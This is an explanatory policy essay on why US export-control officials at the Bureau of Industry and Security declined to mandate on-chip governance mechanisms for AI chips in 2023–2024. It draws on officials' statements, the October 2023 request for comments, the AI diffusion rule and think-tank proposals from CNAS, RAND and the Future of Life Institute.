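# Why US officials did not mandate on-chip AI governance mechanisms in 2023–2024

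## What could officials have required of AI chips?

An on-chip mechanism is a feature in a chip's hardware or firmware (the built-in software that starts and manages the chip) that reports on the chip's use or limits it. Many sources call this a "hardware-enabled mechanism", or HEM. In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed several such mechanisms for AI chips, mainly to help enforce export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces those controls, asked for public comments on one version of the idea in October 2023. In March 2024, it said it did not plan to require any such mechanism. Officials explained this choice only briefly. A mandate was the strongest of several options they had.

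### Chips, export controls and smuggling

AI chips are processors that perform many calculations at once. Most descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images. AI developers use these chips to train a model, by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting it until it performs well, and then to run copies of the finished model for users. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example.

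Governments can also control chips more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. A chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over, and very few companies can make the best ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on this contrast.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The preamble to a follow-up rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explains that the aim was to keep China from getting technology that would advance its military modernisation and surveillance. The press release for that rule, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), lists military planning, logistics, electronic warfare and radar among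 the uses that worried officials. The US control list covers the chips under ECCN 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. An exporter who wants to ship either to a restricted destination must first apply to BIS for a licence. The 2023 rule extended this requirement to more countries, after reports that buyers were getting chips to China through third countries. It also extended the requirement to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company operates.

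Before a chip is exported, the exporter checks the buyer against the Entity List, the BIS blacklist, and obtains a licence if the sale needs one. After that, neither the exporter nor BIS can reliably tell who holds the chip. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

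Smuggling has continued on a larger scale. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of a Californian technology company with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). A check at the time of sale cannot detect the kind of loss alleged in this case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls on chips depend on being able to verify who uses the chips after the sale and for what, but do not themselves provide a way to do so.

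Because officials cannot tell which chips have been diverted, they have to restrict sales to whole countries. CNAS argued that this blocks many harmless buyers and encourages foreign firms to avoid American suppliers. On-chip mechanisms appealed to researchers because they might catch more smuggling and might also let BIS restrict fewer sales.

### Four kinds of mechanism

Location verification checks where a chip is without relying on its owner's word. Servers at known places send the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key that no other chip has, and each server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between chip and server, and several servers together can narrow down the region. A regulator would learn whether a chip sold to Malaysia could still be there, or that it had stopped replying.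 The check would not show what the chip was computing, and alone it would not stop the chip from working. It also would not help against a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, since those chips never move. New US restrictions in November 2026 targeted that practice, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

An operating licence is a digital permission that a chip needs in order to run at full performance. It is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues call "offline licensing", each licence covers a fixed amount of computation. A meter on the chip tracks usage, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another licence. The issuer signs each licence so the owner cannot forge one, ties it to a single chip so the owner cannot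 share it, and numbers it so the owner cannot use it twice. A smuggled chip would therefore keep working for a while and then become much less useful, if the issuer knew to refuse the renewal. The issuer would need another source of information, such as location verification, to know that.

A fixed set is a group of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. Large training runs split the work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so slow links between groups make it hard to combine them into one big machine. BIS used this design as its example in October 2023, with up to 256 AI chips in a set. Fixed sets would hinder training of the largest models without affecting small and medium-sized jobs, but they would give the regulator no information. A set smuggled into China would still work. Chips in large clusters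 also fail fairly often, so the owner would need an authorised way to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser variant, in which a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips that may connect.

Remote attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it is running. Attestation of workloads would let an owner show a regulator how much computation a job had used, whether the job looked like AI training, or perhaps whether the training data included some forbidden set, without handing over the data or the model. An executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and attestation would have given the government a way to check these reports. It would not have directly stopped any job from running. An owner could also submit accurate statements from some chips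 and leave out the rest, so the regulator would need to know which chips the job had used.

Each mechanism depends on a root of trust, the protected part of a chip that holds its secret keys and supports its other security checks. If the Malaysian buyer could read the key out of a chip and load it onto a cheaper device, the buyer could leave that device in Malaysia to answer the location servers and send the real chip to China. For an operating licence, the chip has to store the issuer's public key, which is not secret, in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Otherwise, the owner could substitute their own key and issue licences at will. A root of trust can also confirm that the firmware is genuine before the chip starts.

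Ordinary commercial chips already have security features of this sort. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) cites the iPhone, which uses them to block unauthorised applications. These features mostly protect the owner from outsiders, but in export control the owner may be the attacker and have plenty of time to work on the chip. The root of trust therefore also needs tamper resistance, meaning protection against someone who physically holds the chip.

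### From research money to a mandate

The least intrusive thing the government could have done was pay for research, for instance through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) or through public prizes for finding flaws in existing security features. This would not have changed a chip classified under ECCN 3A090 that a reseller supplied to a data centre in Malaysia in early 2024, but it might have made a later chip harder to tamper with.

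A voluntary standard would give the industry a common description of what a secure mechanism has to do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, already publishes a standard with four increasing levels of security for cryptographic hardware. The manufacturer of the Malaysian chip could have followed a similar standard for AI chips, and a careful reseller could have insisted on it, but a smuggler would have bought a chip without the mechanism.

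With purchase incentives, the government begins to use its money or buying power to encourage chips with the feature. It might prefer them for its own data centres, subsidise other buyers, or promise in advance to buy chips that do not exist yet, as governments have done with vaccines. The Malaysian data centre might then get a chip with the feature because the manufacturer had decided to put it in every unit, or it might equally get an older model without it.

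Officials could have offered an exemption from export controls as a reward for building a governance mechanism into a chip. BIS raised this possibility in 2023, when it sought designs that would prevent a chip from training large models and suggested that such chips could be removed from entries 3A090 and 4A090. The Malaysian data centre would have gained almost nothing from the exemption when buying its chip, because an ordinary Malaysian buyer needed no licence at the time. But it could have resold the chip more easily, since the restrictions attached to those entries would no longer have applied to a shipment from Malaysia to China. Preventing the chip from training large models in China would then have depended entirely on the technical limit, which is presumably why BIS wanted designs that were difficult to circumvent.

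An export licence condition is a requirement that the exporter or buyer must meet for a licensed shipment to be lawful. BIS could let the reseller ship the chip only if location verification is active and the data centre keeps answering the checks. CNAS suggested a softer form for countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, in which BIS would normally approve licences for chips with the feature and refuse them for chips without it. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes staggered deadlines, because manufacturers could introduce some mechanisms quickly and others only after years of research.

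However, BIS could attach a condition only to a licence, and in 2024 an ordinary sale to Malaysia did not require one. BIS would first have had to extend the licence requirement to Malaysia. It did so on 19 November 2026, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The extension excludes many buyers with American headquarters, as the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains. BIS could now attach a condition to the same sale, and an exemption would be worth more to the seller than it was in 2024.

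A mandate for all such chips would not be tied to a particular sale. The Malaysian chip would have the feature because every chip of its class would have it, including those in Texas. This matters for smuggling because someone who buys chips inside the United States and secretly sends them abroad never applies for a licence, and so is never bound by its conditions. A mandate could require a mechanism to be installed without requiring it to be switched on, and CNAS noted that the government could hold an installed mechanism in reserve.

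Rules can also fall between these last two options. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill, would cover only exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports within a year of enactment, but its definition of the term includes periodic audits at the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department could thus apply the law to the Malaysian data centre by sending an auditor, with no new feature on the chip, although the smuggler with the 2,400 chips had prepared for inspectors.

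The order from weak to strong only roughly reflects how much pressure a company would feel. An exemption for chips with the feature is optional on paper, but if the controls close a large enough market, a manufacturer that wants to sell there again has little choice but to add the feature.

### Whose reasons?

The reasons for stopping short of a mandate come from three kinds of source, which do not carry equal weight. One is statements by the responsible officials, including rules, press releases and testimony. The military purpose of the 2022 controls is a reason officials stated in this way. Such statements are the best evidence of the motives the government was willing to give, although officials may leave things out.

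The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, filed *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) on 17 January 2024 in response to the October rule. A filing like this proves that officials received an industry argument, but not that the argument moved them or that every member company believed it. In March 2026, the association described the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said that staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed.

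When analysts infer a reason for the lack of a mandate, they are explaining from the outside what would have made one unwise or difficult. In January 2024, for example, CNAS judged that existing chip security needed hardening before anyone relied on it against determined attackers. This technical assessment is fairly credible because it came from people who favoured on-chip governance, but it does not show whether anyone at BIS had the same worry or acted on it.

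In its October 2023 request for comments, BIS asked how hard a design would be to circumvent, how long it would take to reach the market, what it would cost and whether anyone would buy it. The questions were about an exemption, so an analyst who reads them as official objections to a mandate is inferring a motive.

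## What did officials say and do?

The public record is short. Between October 2023 and January 2025, BIS asked the public one question about on-chip mechanisms, three of its senior officials answered a reporter's question about them, and BIS then added a location check to the application requirements for some foreign data centres. Only the answers to the reporter included a reason for not mandating the mechanisms.

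### An offer of exemption, October 2023

In its chip rule of 25 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls and asked the public seven questions. In Question 2, it offered to exempt chips from entries 3A090 and 4A090 if they had a built-in limit that stopped anyone from combining large numbers of them to train "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". Dual-use models have both civilian and military applications. BIS gave fixed sets of chips as an example and invited proposals for other hardware that would limit training.

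A manufacturer that ignored the offer would have kept selling ordinary chips under the existing rules. In Question 5, BIS also sought to narrow the controls, asking how it could redraw the thresholds of 3A090 to cover only chips of concern for training large AI systems. Neither question was about smuggling. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS replied to comments on its 2022 controls by saying that it intended them "to be as focused as possible".

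The details BIS asked for suggest what officials doubted. It wanted designs "that would be difficult to circumvent", since the exemption would have relied on the built-in limit alone. The example already included a tamperproof root of trust, so officials knew the design depended on keeping secret keys from the chip's owner, but apparently they did not yet have a design they trusted to do this.

BIS also asked how long it would take, and how much it would cost, to bring a design to market, which implies that officials did not expect to find one already on sale. Finally, it asked about demand, which matters for an exemption because a manufacturer will build the exempt chip only if enough customers want a product that cannot join a large cluster. Under a mandate, no American company could sell a chip without the feature, so the worry would instead be that customers might buy from someone else.

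BIS may have asked these questions about cost and timing because it hoped to go ahead, so they do not show that it objected even to the exemption. But when BIS thought a matter urgent, it was willing to act first and take comments later. It did this with the October 2022 controls, and explained in the 2023 rule that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. Those controls applied to existing chips, which BIS could define by their performance. A requirement for fixed sets would have depended on a product that BIS was still asking people to design.

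### The news conference of March 2024

At a news conference on 27 March 2024, a reporter from a trade publication asked BIS officials about two proposals. One was for chip companies to use GPS-like location tracking on their exports. The other was to build in mechanisms that would let chips work only in situations that complied with export controls or the terms of an export licence. The officials said they knew of these ideas and were not currently planning any mandate, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports*.

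Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, said there was "no technological silver bullet out there" and that BIS would not try to require on-chip mechanisms until someone had shown them to be "workable". This appears to be the most direct explanation that any official gave in public.

Estevez put the burden of proof on the people who wanted a mandate, and did not say that BIS would run or fund tests. He also did not define "workable". A mechanism could be unworkable because it gives wrong answers, a determined owner can defeat it, it slows the chip down, or BIS cannot check that companies have installed it. His statement therefore does not show that he considered on-chip mechanisms insecure or too expensive. It also does not rule out a later mandate if someone proves that the mechanisms are workable.

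Estevez then cited his experience at the Defense Department, where he had been principal deputy under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics before joining BIS. He said he had spent much of his time there trying to track sensitive goods inside shipping containers, which was "not as easy as we think".

This experience is more relevant to the first proposal than to the second. Tracking a container requires a device that keeps its power and signal throughout the journey. The location verification that researchers had in mind would work on a chip running in a data centre and connected to the internet, and would not follow the chip in transit. The difficulties of tracking containers also have little to do with an operating licence or a fixed set. Estevez may have meant more broadly that tracking systems that sound simple are often hard to run. That would be a reasonable lesson for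 a logistics official to draw, but it is a reason to test a mechanism and does not show that any particular one would fail.

He called such proposals "kind of interesting", but added that "good ideas are just good ideas". He said that some of them come to fruition every now and then.

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, said BIS was "extremely grateful" for the due diligence companies already did, meaning the checks a seller makes on its buyers. She said BIS had "a very strong ask of industry" to find out where chips were going, especially advanced ones, and whether they might end up in Russia, Iran or Belarus. "But we're not mandating that specific tracking," she said. Kendler described what BIS was relying on instead of a mandate, but did not say why it preferred this. The countries she named are a little surprising, since the controls on AI chips were mainly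 about China.

Matthew Axelrod, the top export enforcement official, called the proposals "interesting" and said BIS was always taking in such ideas and thinking about them. Axelrod, whose agents would have been the main users of any location data, did not object to the proposals or ask for a mandate.

Export Compliance Daily wrote that officials had "no immediate plans" and interpreted their remarks as suggesting that the technology needed more study. That is a fair reading of what Estevez said, but in the remarks it quotes, nobody announced a study or said what evidence would be enough.

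The next day, Estevez, the head of BIS, spoke to exporters at the agency's own conference and was less satisfied with due diligence than Kendler had been. In *Keynote Remarks BIS Update Conference 2024*, Estevez (2024) said that traditional due diligence "is not sufficient", especially for companies with complicated distribution networks. He thought companies' existing checks were letting controlled goods through, though he was talking about American semiconductors in Russian weapons, and most of those chips are much simpler than AI chips. He wanted companies to devote more resources to vetting intermediaries and to "tracking controlled product", but he left the method to them.

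### Executive actions without chip features

During these discussions, the Biden administration issued several other documents on AI chips or large AI models. In each, officials sought information or assurances from companies and governments.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI tasked BIS with collecting reports from AI developers. In his March speech, Estevez said BIS was carrying out the order by proposing reporting requirements for companies training large models that could threaten national security. BIS would therefore learn about training runs from the developers. Estevez did not mention using remote attestation to check their reports.

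BIS had a more obvious opportunity to ask for on-chip mechanisms on 2 October 2024, when it extended its validated end user programme to data centres. A validated end user is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Approval would let a data centre in a restricted country, though not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, buy advanced AI chips quickly and in large numbers. BIS was in a strong position to set terms because buyers were seeking special treatment. It expected only about ten applications, so it could have examined each one closely.

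Under the terms BIS set out in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to list its current and potential customers and disclose any relationship with organisations on US blacklists. It had to describe its physical security, cybersecurity, network and rules on staff access, estimate how much computing power each use would need, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The host country's government had to give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. After approval, the data centre had to report twice a year on which chips it held, when they had arrived, who was using them and for what.

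On-chip mechanisms might have supplied much of this information. Location verification could have supported the inventory, and remote attestation could have supported the account of how customers used the chips. BIS chose to get the same information from paperwork and inspections. It reserved the right to tailor the conditions to the risks of each case, so it could perhaps have added a technical condition to a particular approval. The example conditions it published covered site security, inspections, and limits on who could use the chips and how much computing power they could have, but did not include any chip features.

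The rule shows how BIS preferred to deal with the risk of diversion when it wrote binding conditions only six months after the news conference. It does not show that officials had considered on-chip mechanisms for the programme and rejected them. BIS built the new authorisation on an older one for buyers in China and India, and may simply have added to it.

Later that month, on 24 October, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted it in the preamble to its January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The quoted passages describe in general terms the benefits that AI could bring if people use it properly, and warn that misuse could threaten national security, strengthen authoritarian governments and facilitate human rights abuses. They contain no policy on chip features.

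### A location check in the AI diffusion rule

The January 2025 rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, was the administration's last major change to the chip controls. In it, BIS required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Companies based in 18 allied or partner destinations, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use there without a licence once they had certified that they would follow certain rules. Most other countries faced a cap on the total computing power they could import.

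BIS explained that a worldwide licence requirement would let it impose conditions on transactions to reduce the risk of diversion or misuse. In 2023 and 2024, it could not impose such conditions on the many exports that needed no licence. The new requirement gave officials a way to make on-chip mechanisms a general condition of export licences, had they wanted to.

BIS used location verification in one limited part of the rule, the applications for "national" approval under the data-centre programme. National approval covered one country at a time and was open to companies based almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. "Universal" approval was for companies based in the United States or the 18 partner destinations, and it let them build in many countries. According to AGORA's archived copy of the regulatory text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS added a requirement that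 applicants for national approval submit "an overview of the applicant's ability to verify" that their chips had not left the authorised country, for example "from the ping times to nearby secure servers".

Ping times are the reply delays used in location verification, so BIS was describing the method that researchers had proposed. The approvals were valuable because a company with national approval could hold a growing amount of computing power in each country. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* treats 26.9 million of the rule's units of processing performance as about 1,700 Nvidia H100s. On that conversion, the limit for one company in one country would have risen from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027.

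But this fell far short of a mandate. BIS asked for an overview of an ability, as one part of an application it would judge on many other grounds. It gave ping times as an example, so an applicant could have proposed another method. The provision placed no duty on Nvidia or any other chipmaker. It also did not specify who would run the servers or whether BIS would see the results. If the data centre ran the check itself and only told BIS that it had found no problems, BIS would still be relying on the owner's word.

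Many other buyers did not have to answer such an item. A company with universal approval had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries and report twice a year how many chips it had at each site. Under a separate exception, a buyer in most countries could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence or a location check. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* predicted that this exception would be the weakest part of the controls, because a smuggler can set up a new shell company cheaply.

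One requirement in the rule mentioned hardware. Data centres with either type of approval had until January 2026 to put in place "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering". This requirement applied to the data centre's operator. BIS did not say that the mechanisms had to be inside the chip, so an operator might have tried to comply with sensors on its server cabinets.

BIS did not include the exemption it had raised in question 2 among the new licence exceptions. It created three exceptions for AI chips. One depended on where the buyer was based, one was for private companies that develop, produce or store chips on their way to other customers, and one was for small quantities. A built-in limit on training would not have helped a chip qualify for any of them. BIS did not explain in these provisions why it left the exemption out. The reason could have been the quality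 of the proposals it received, a change of priorities, or a lack of time.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* called the location provision the most concrete case of BIS making export access depend on a security feature. The paper, which favours such conditions, also suggested why BIS had not gone further. Officials find it hard to write a precise specification for technology that does not yet exist or few people use. They might lack the time, money or expertise to test the mechanisms themselves, and they might fear that buyers would tamper with the chips after export. They also had too few staff to develop many new conditions. These reasons are an analyst's inferences. They fit reasonably well with what Estevez said about workability, but the paper does not quote any official giving them.

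At least some officials must have thought ping times plausible enough to name in a regulation. That does not necessarily mean BIS had changed its mind about workability in the ten months since the news conference. Asking applicants what they can do is also an easy way to find out whether a method works, and it is consistent with Estevez's position that someone else should prove it first.

BIS had little chance to learn from the answers because the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule just before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* dates the announcement to 12 May. BIS said that the rule stifled innovation, was overly complex and had damaged diplomatic relations. These complaints were about the whole framework, and because they came from a new administration, they are not evidence of why officials had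 held back in 2023 and 2024.

### Reasons that officials did not give

Estevez looked back on almost three years in the job in a long public interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the day after BIS issued the diffusion rule. CSIS's transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2024), is dated 14 January 2024, but the year must be 2025, because Estevez says the diffusion rule came out "yesterday" and discusses the coming handover to the Trump administration.

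Estevez did not mention on-chip mechanisms, although smuggling came up. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, said that China was committed to smuggling in AI chips and complained that BIS's budget had stayed flat. Estevez agreed that BIS needed more resources. He had already said he would spend more money on a new computer system, more agents, more licensing officers, and tracking software for his agents, none of which required a change to the chips.

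Estevez also admitted that BIS had set the wrong technical threshold in its October 2022 chip controls and that almost nobody on his team had ever made a semiconductor. After talking to chipmakers and AI companies, BIS corrected the threshold in October 2023, in the same rule that contained question 2. The mistake may help explain the agency's caution that year, because officials who had just fixed it might well want outside advice before specifying a feature for every AI chip. Estevez did not make this connection himself.

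In these documents and remarks, officials did not give several of the reasons that people commonly cite for the lack of a mandate. None said that an on-chip mechanism would create a security hole, or that an enemy might use it to shut down American chips. Estevez warned at CSIS that a software update could turn a car into a "brick". The same fear could apply to a chip that someone can disable remotely, but he was explaining why the government was banning certain Chinese components from cars.

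No official said that a mandate would cost too much or drive foreign customers away. BIS asked about cost and demand in question 2, but only in connection with the exemption. In the same rule, it said it shared concerns about "unilateral controls that create an unlevel playing field" for American companies. At CSIS, Estevez said he did not want to harm a company so much that the country lost innovation, because that would also be a national security risk. These remarks show that officials cared about the effect of export controls on American firms, but not that anyone at BIS had estimated what a chip mandate would do to sales.

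No official said that an ally had objected to on-chip mechanisms, or that BIS was waiting for one to agree. In his March 2024 speech, Estevez said that controls work best when other countries join in, and that acting alone can undermine American technological leadership, but he was talking about export controls in general and the 2022 and 2023 chip rules in particular.

Estevez complained about his budget and staffing in that speech and at CSIS, but he did not say that these problems were why BIS had not mandated on-chip mechanisms. No official said that BIS lacked the legal authority to mandate them.

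Some of these considerations probably played a part. Estevez told the March conference that before BIS adopts a control, it asks whether the control would achieve its purpose, how it would affect American technological leadership, whether it would have side effects, whether allies would act too, and whether BIS could enforce it. A proposal for a chip mandate would presumably have faced the same questions. Officials may have said more in private or before Congress, where Estevez had testified the week before. But when a reporter asked Estevez directly, the reason he gave was that nobody had yet shown that the technology would work.

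## What had think tanks asked for?

Most of the researchers who had proposed on-chip mechanisms first wanted the government to organise and pay for research, and to reward companies that built the features. Some expected this work to lead to a mandate, but none of the main papers recommended that BIS impose one in 2024, and only one submission to the agency came close to doing so.

### A mandate at the end of a long programme

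The most detailed plan was *Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS published on 8 January 2024 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank. In it, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware was genuine and up to date. Where the rules required an operating licence, it would also check that the chip had a current one. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

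CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of serious technical effort to make the hardware secure enough. If they had started the day the paper was published, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. BIS held its news conference eleven weeks after publication, so by CNAS's estimate nobody could have complied with a mandate for the full design at that point.

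CNAS suggested starting with weaker versions. Manufacturers could first send exported chips a firmware update containing an early operating licence, linked to the terms of the export licence. This would be an extra precaution for shipments already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. The next step would be tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves a permanent trace. These would not stop a determined owner from tampering, but occasional inspections could detect it. Later generations would be closer to tamper-proof and would need fewer inspections.

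CNAS set no deadline for the government, but it wanted officials to begin at once because it expected development to take months at best and more likely years. Its goal went further than most of its individual requests. It wanted the mechanisms "built into all export-controlled data center AI chips", and wrote of a time when the government would have "mandated" the security features in the most powerful ones. CNAS therefore envisaged a mandate, but as the result of a programme that had not started.

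In April 2024, James Petrie, a researcher who built on the CNAS work, argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie 2024) that a first version could arrive sooner. Petrie thought a firmware update alone might add offline licensing to chips with common security features within a year. Petrie conceded that this would not be fully secure, but expected that it could make workarounds unreliable or very expensive. On that schedule, regulators could have had an imperfect mechanism by spring 2025. Whether it would have counted as "workable" depends on how much cheating Estevez was prepared to tolerate.

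The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, came closest to requesting a mandate. On 21 February 2024, its *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) recommended that BIS "consider requiring the more robust secure enclaves" on advanced chips. A secure enclave is an area of memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the system. The rule would have required hardware that on-chip mechanisms could build on, but it would not have required chips to report their location or limit their own use. According to Chaudhry and Klein, Nvidia's H100 already had an enclave, so the rule might have changed little for the leading product at the time.

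Chaudhry and Klein also sketched a much stronger scheme, in which regulation could require every GPU to have a limit on the size of the cluster it could join, and developers could need a licence for large training runs. This would have been a full mandate, but they presented it as an idea that the institute might demonstrate later and left it out of their formal recommendations.

Their evidence so far was a prototype. The institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, had run an AI model inside an enclave on Intel processors. The model's owner could lease it to another organisation without exposing the model, measure how much the borrower used it, and switch it off. Chaudhry and Klein acknowledged that the prototype's performance and some possible hardware attacks were still obstacles to deployment. They described their main proposal as a pilot programme and asked BIS to help chipmakers and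 other experts audit and test existing security features.

### Research money, market access and licence conditions

CNAS wanted the White House to start the work with an executive order, which would have set up an interagency group but placed no requirements on chipmakers. NIST would have led the group, with staff from the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies. A panel from industry and universities would have advised it. CNAS argued that on-chip governance would need long cooperation between government and industry, and that an order would speed it up.

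NIST would also coordinate research that could happen outside the chip companies. CNAS gave the example of a tamper-proof enclosure, which nobody can open or alter without stopping the chip from working properly. NIST would write technical standards and publish reference designs for companies to adopt. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency would run programmes to find security flaws and reward outsiders who reported them.

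The main incentive in CNAS's report was a promise by the Commerce Department to give chip companies better access to foreign customers if they built specified security features into controlled products. For example, the department could agree not to extend export controls to more countries, or relax its policy of normally refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China. CNAS called this an "advance export market commitment" in the report, which CNAS (2024) shortened in its press release to "advance market commitments". The name is confusing because an advance market commitment is normally a promise to buy something, and the government would not have bought anything under this proposal.

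CNAS liked this arrangement because export controls had cost the companies so much revenue that the prospect of regaining some of it could lead them to fund the research without public money. But a company would have to invest for years based on a promise about future export policy. BIS had tightened its chip controls a year after introducing them, so a company might reasonably have doubted that the promise would last.

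RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took up BIS's offer of an exemption. Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues published the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* on 18 January 2024. Its subtitle begins "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items Otherwise Classified", which is nearly the wording of BIS's request for comments. The paper covers two ways to limit the uses of American-designed chips, offline licensing and fixed sets, according to RAND's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

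RAND was thus supplying designs for an incentive scheme, in which a sufficiently secure design would earn an exemption. BIS would still have had to decide how secure a design had to be.

By December 2024, CNAS had narrowed its requests. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, made three recommendations, which covered research, export licensing and standards. None called for an executive order or a mandate. The paper supported more investment in several designs without strongly favouring any one.

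On research, the authors said that Natcast, the non-profit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center, should announce a programme for on-chip mechanisms and invite proposals, perhaps as a "grand challenge". They suggested that the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons, a network for turning laboratory work into prototypes, could build early versions, and that DARPA could take on riskier projects.

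On licensing, CNAS asked the Commerce Department to define a set of features that would protect a chip from new export restrictions. Companies would build the features to avoid rules they otherwise expected to face. This reversed the emphasis of the January 2024 plan, which had also offered to relax restrictions already in force. CNAS suggested starting with location verification as a condition for easier licences. BIS could later add offline licensing or limits on fast connections between chips, which would make a smuggled chip less valuable.

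On standards, NIST would compare its existing security levels with work such as Caliptra, an open specification for hardware-level chip security, to find what was missing for on-chip mechanisms. The result would be voluntary at first, but CNAS noted that regulators could refer to it in their rules.

CNAS wanted officials to move quickly on country-level location verification, which it thought companies could implement immediately. It warned that rushing mechanisms with more serious consequences might force a choice between security and usability. Estevez could have agreed with much of this. The clearest difference was over location verification, because in March he had treated tracking as something others still had to prove.

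### Requests that left the chip alone

A group of CNAS experts answered BIS's request for comments on the same day as the Future of Life Institute. To stop diversion, CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) recommended a chip registry, random inspections and new country groups based on smuggling risk. The experts had estimated that by 2025 smugglers linked to China might obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if BIS did not change its approach. On-chip features were not among the comment's main recommendations, although Fist's earlier research informed it.

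This was consistent with CNAS's January report, which said that on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track who owned each chip and, in some settings, inspections. BIS could have introduced a registry for chips already on sale while companies worked on secure hardware.

In *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition*, the Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank, asked only for an assessment. The Commerce Department would examine whether on-chip mechanisms could strengthen controls on the chips' end users, and how much access China had to controlled chips through cloud services. The think tank also complained that funding for BIS had not kept up with licence applications, which had doubled to 40,000 a year over a decade.

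The Senate Appropriations Committee took up the idea of a study in July 2024, when it directed the Commerce Department to report on the feasibility of "future steps in this area", as CNAS noted in December. The instruction was in the committee's report on a spending bill. It was weaker than a statute would have been, and it did not require chipmakers to do anything. The bill went no further that year after it was placed on the Senate calendar on 25 July, the last action listed in LegiList's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024).

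### The case against debating "trusted chips"

Some policy researchers doubted that a general push for secure chips would help. In CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, Andreas Schumacher, a visiting fellow, argued that the debate risked distracting governments from problems they could solve with existing tools. The paper's text gives no date, but it seems to come from late 2024, because Schumacher describes a US rule on Chinese technology in connected cars as a proposal. That would be too late to explain what BIS officials said in March.

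Schumacher complained that people used "trusted" for very different things. An engineer could use it to describe a small processor with built-in cryptography, while the Defense Department could use it to describe a chip from an approved supplier. Some policymakers wanted to use the label to keep other countries' chips out of American and allied markets. A government that tried to cover all these aims with one definition would fail at most of them.

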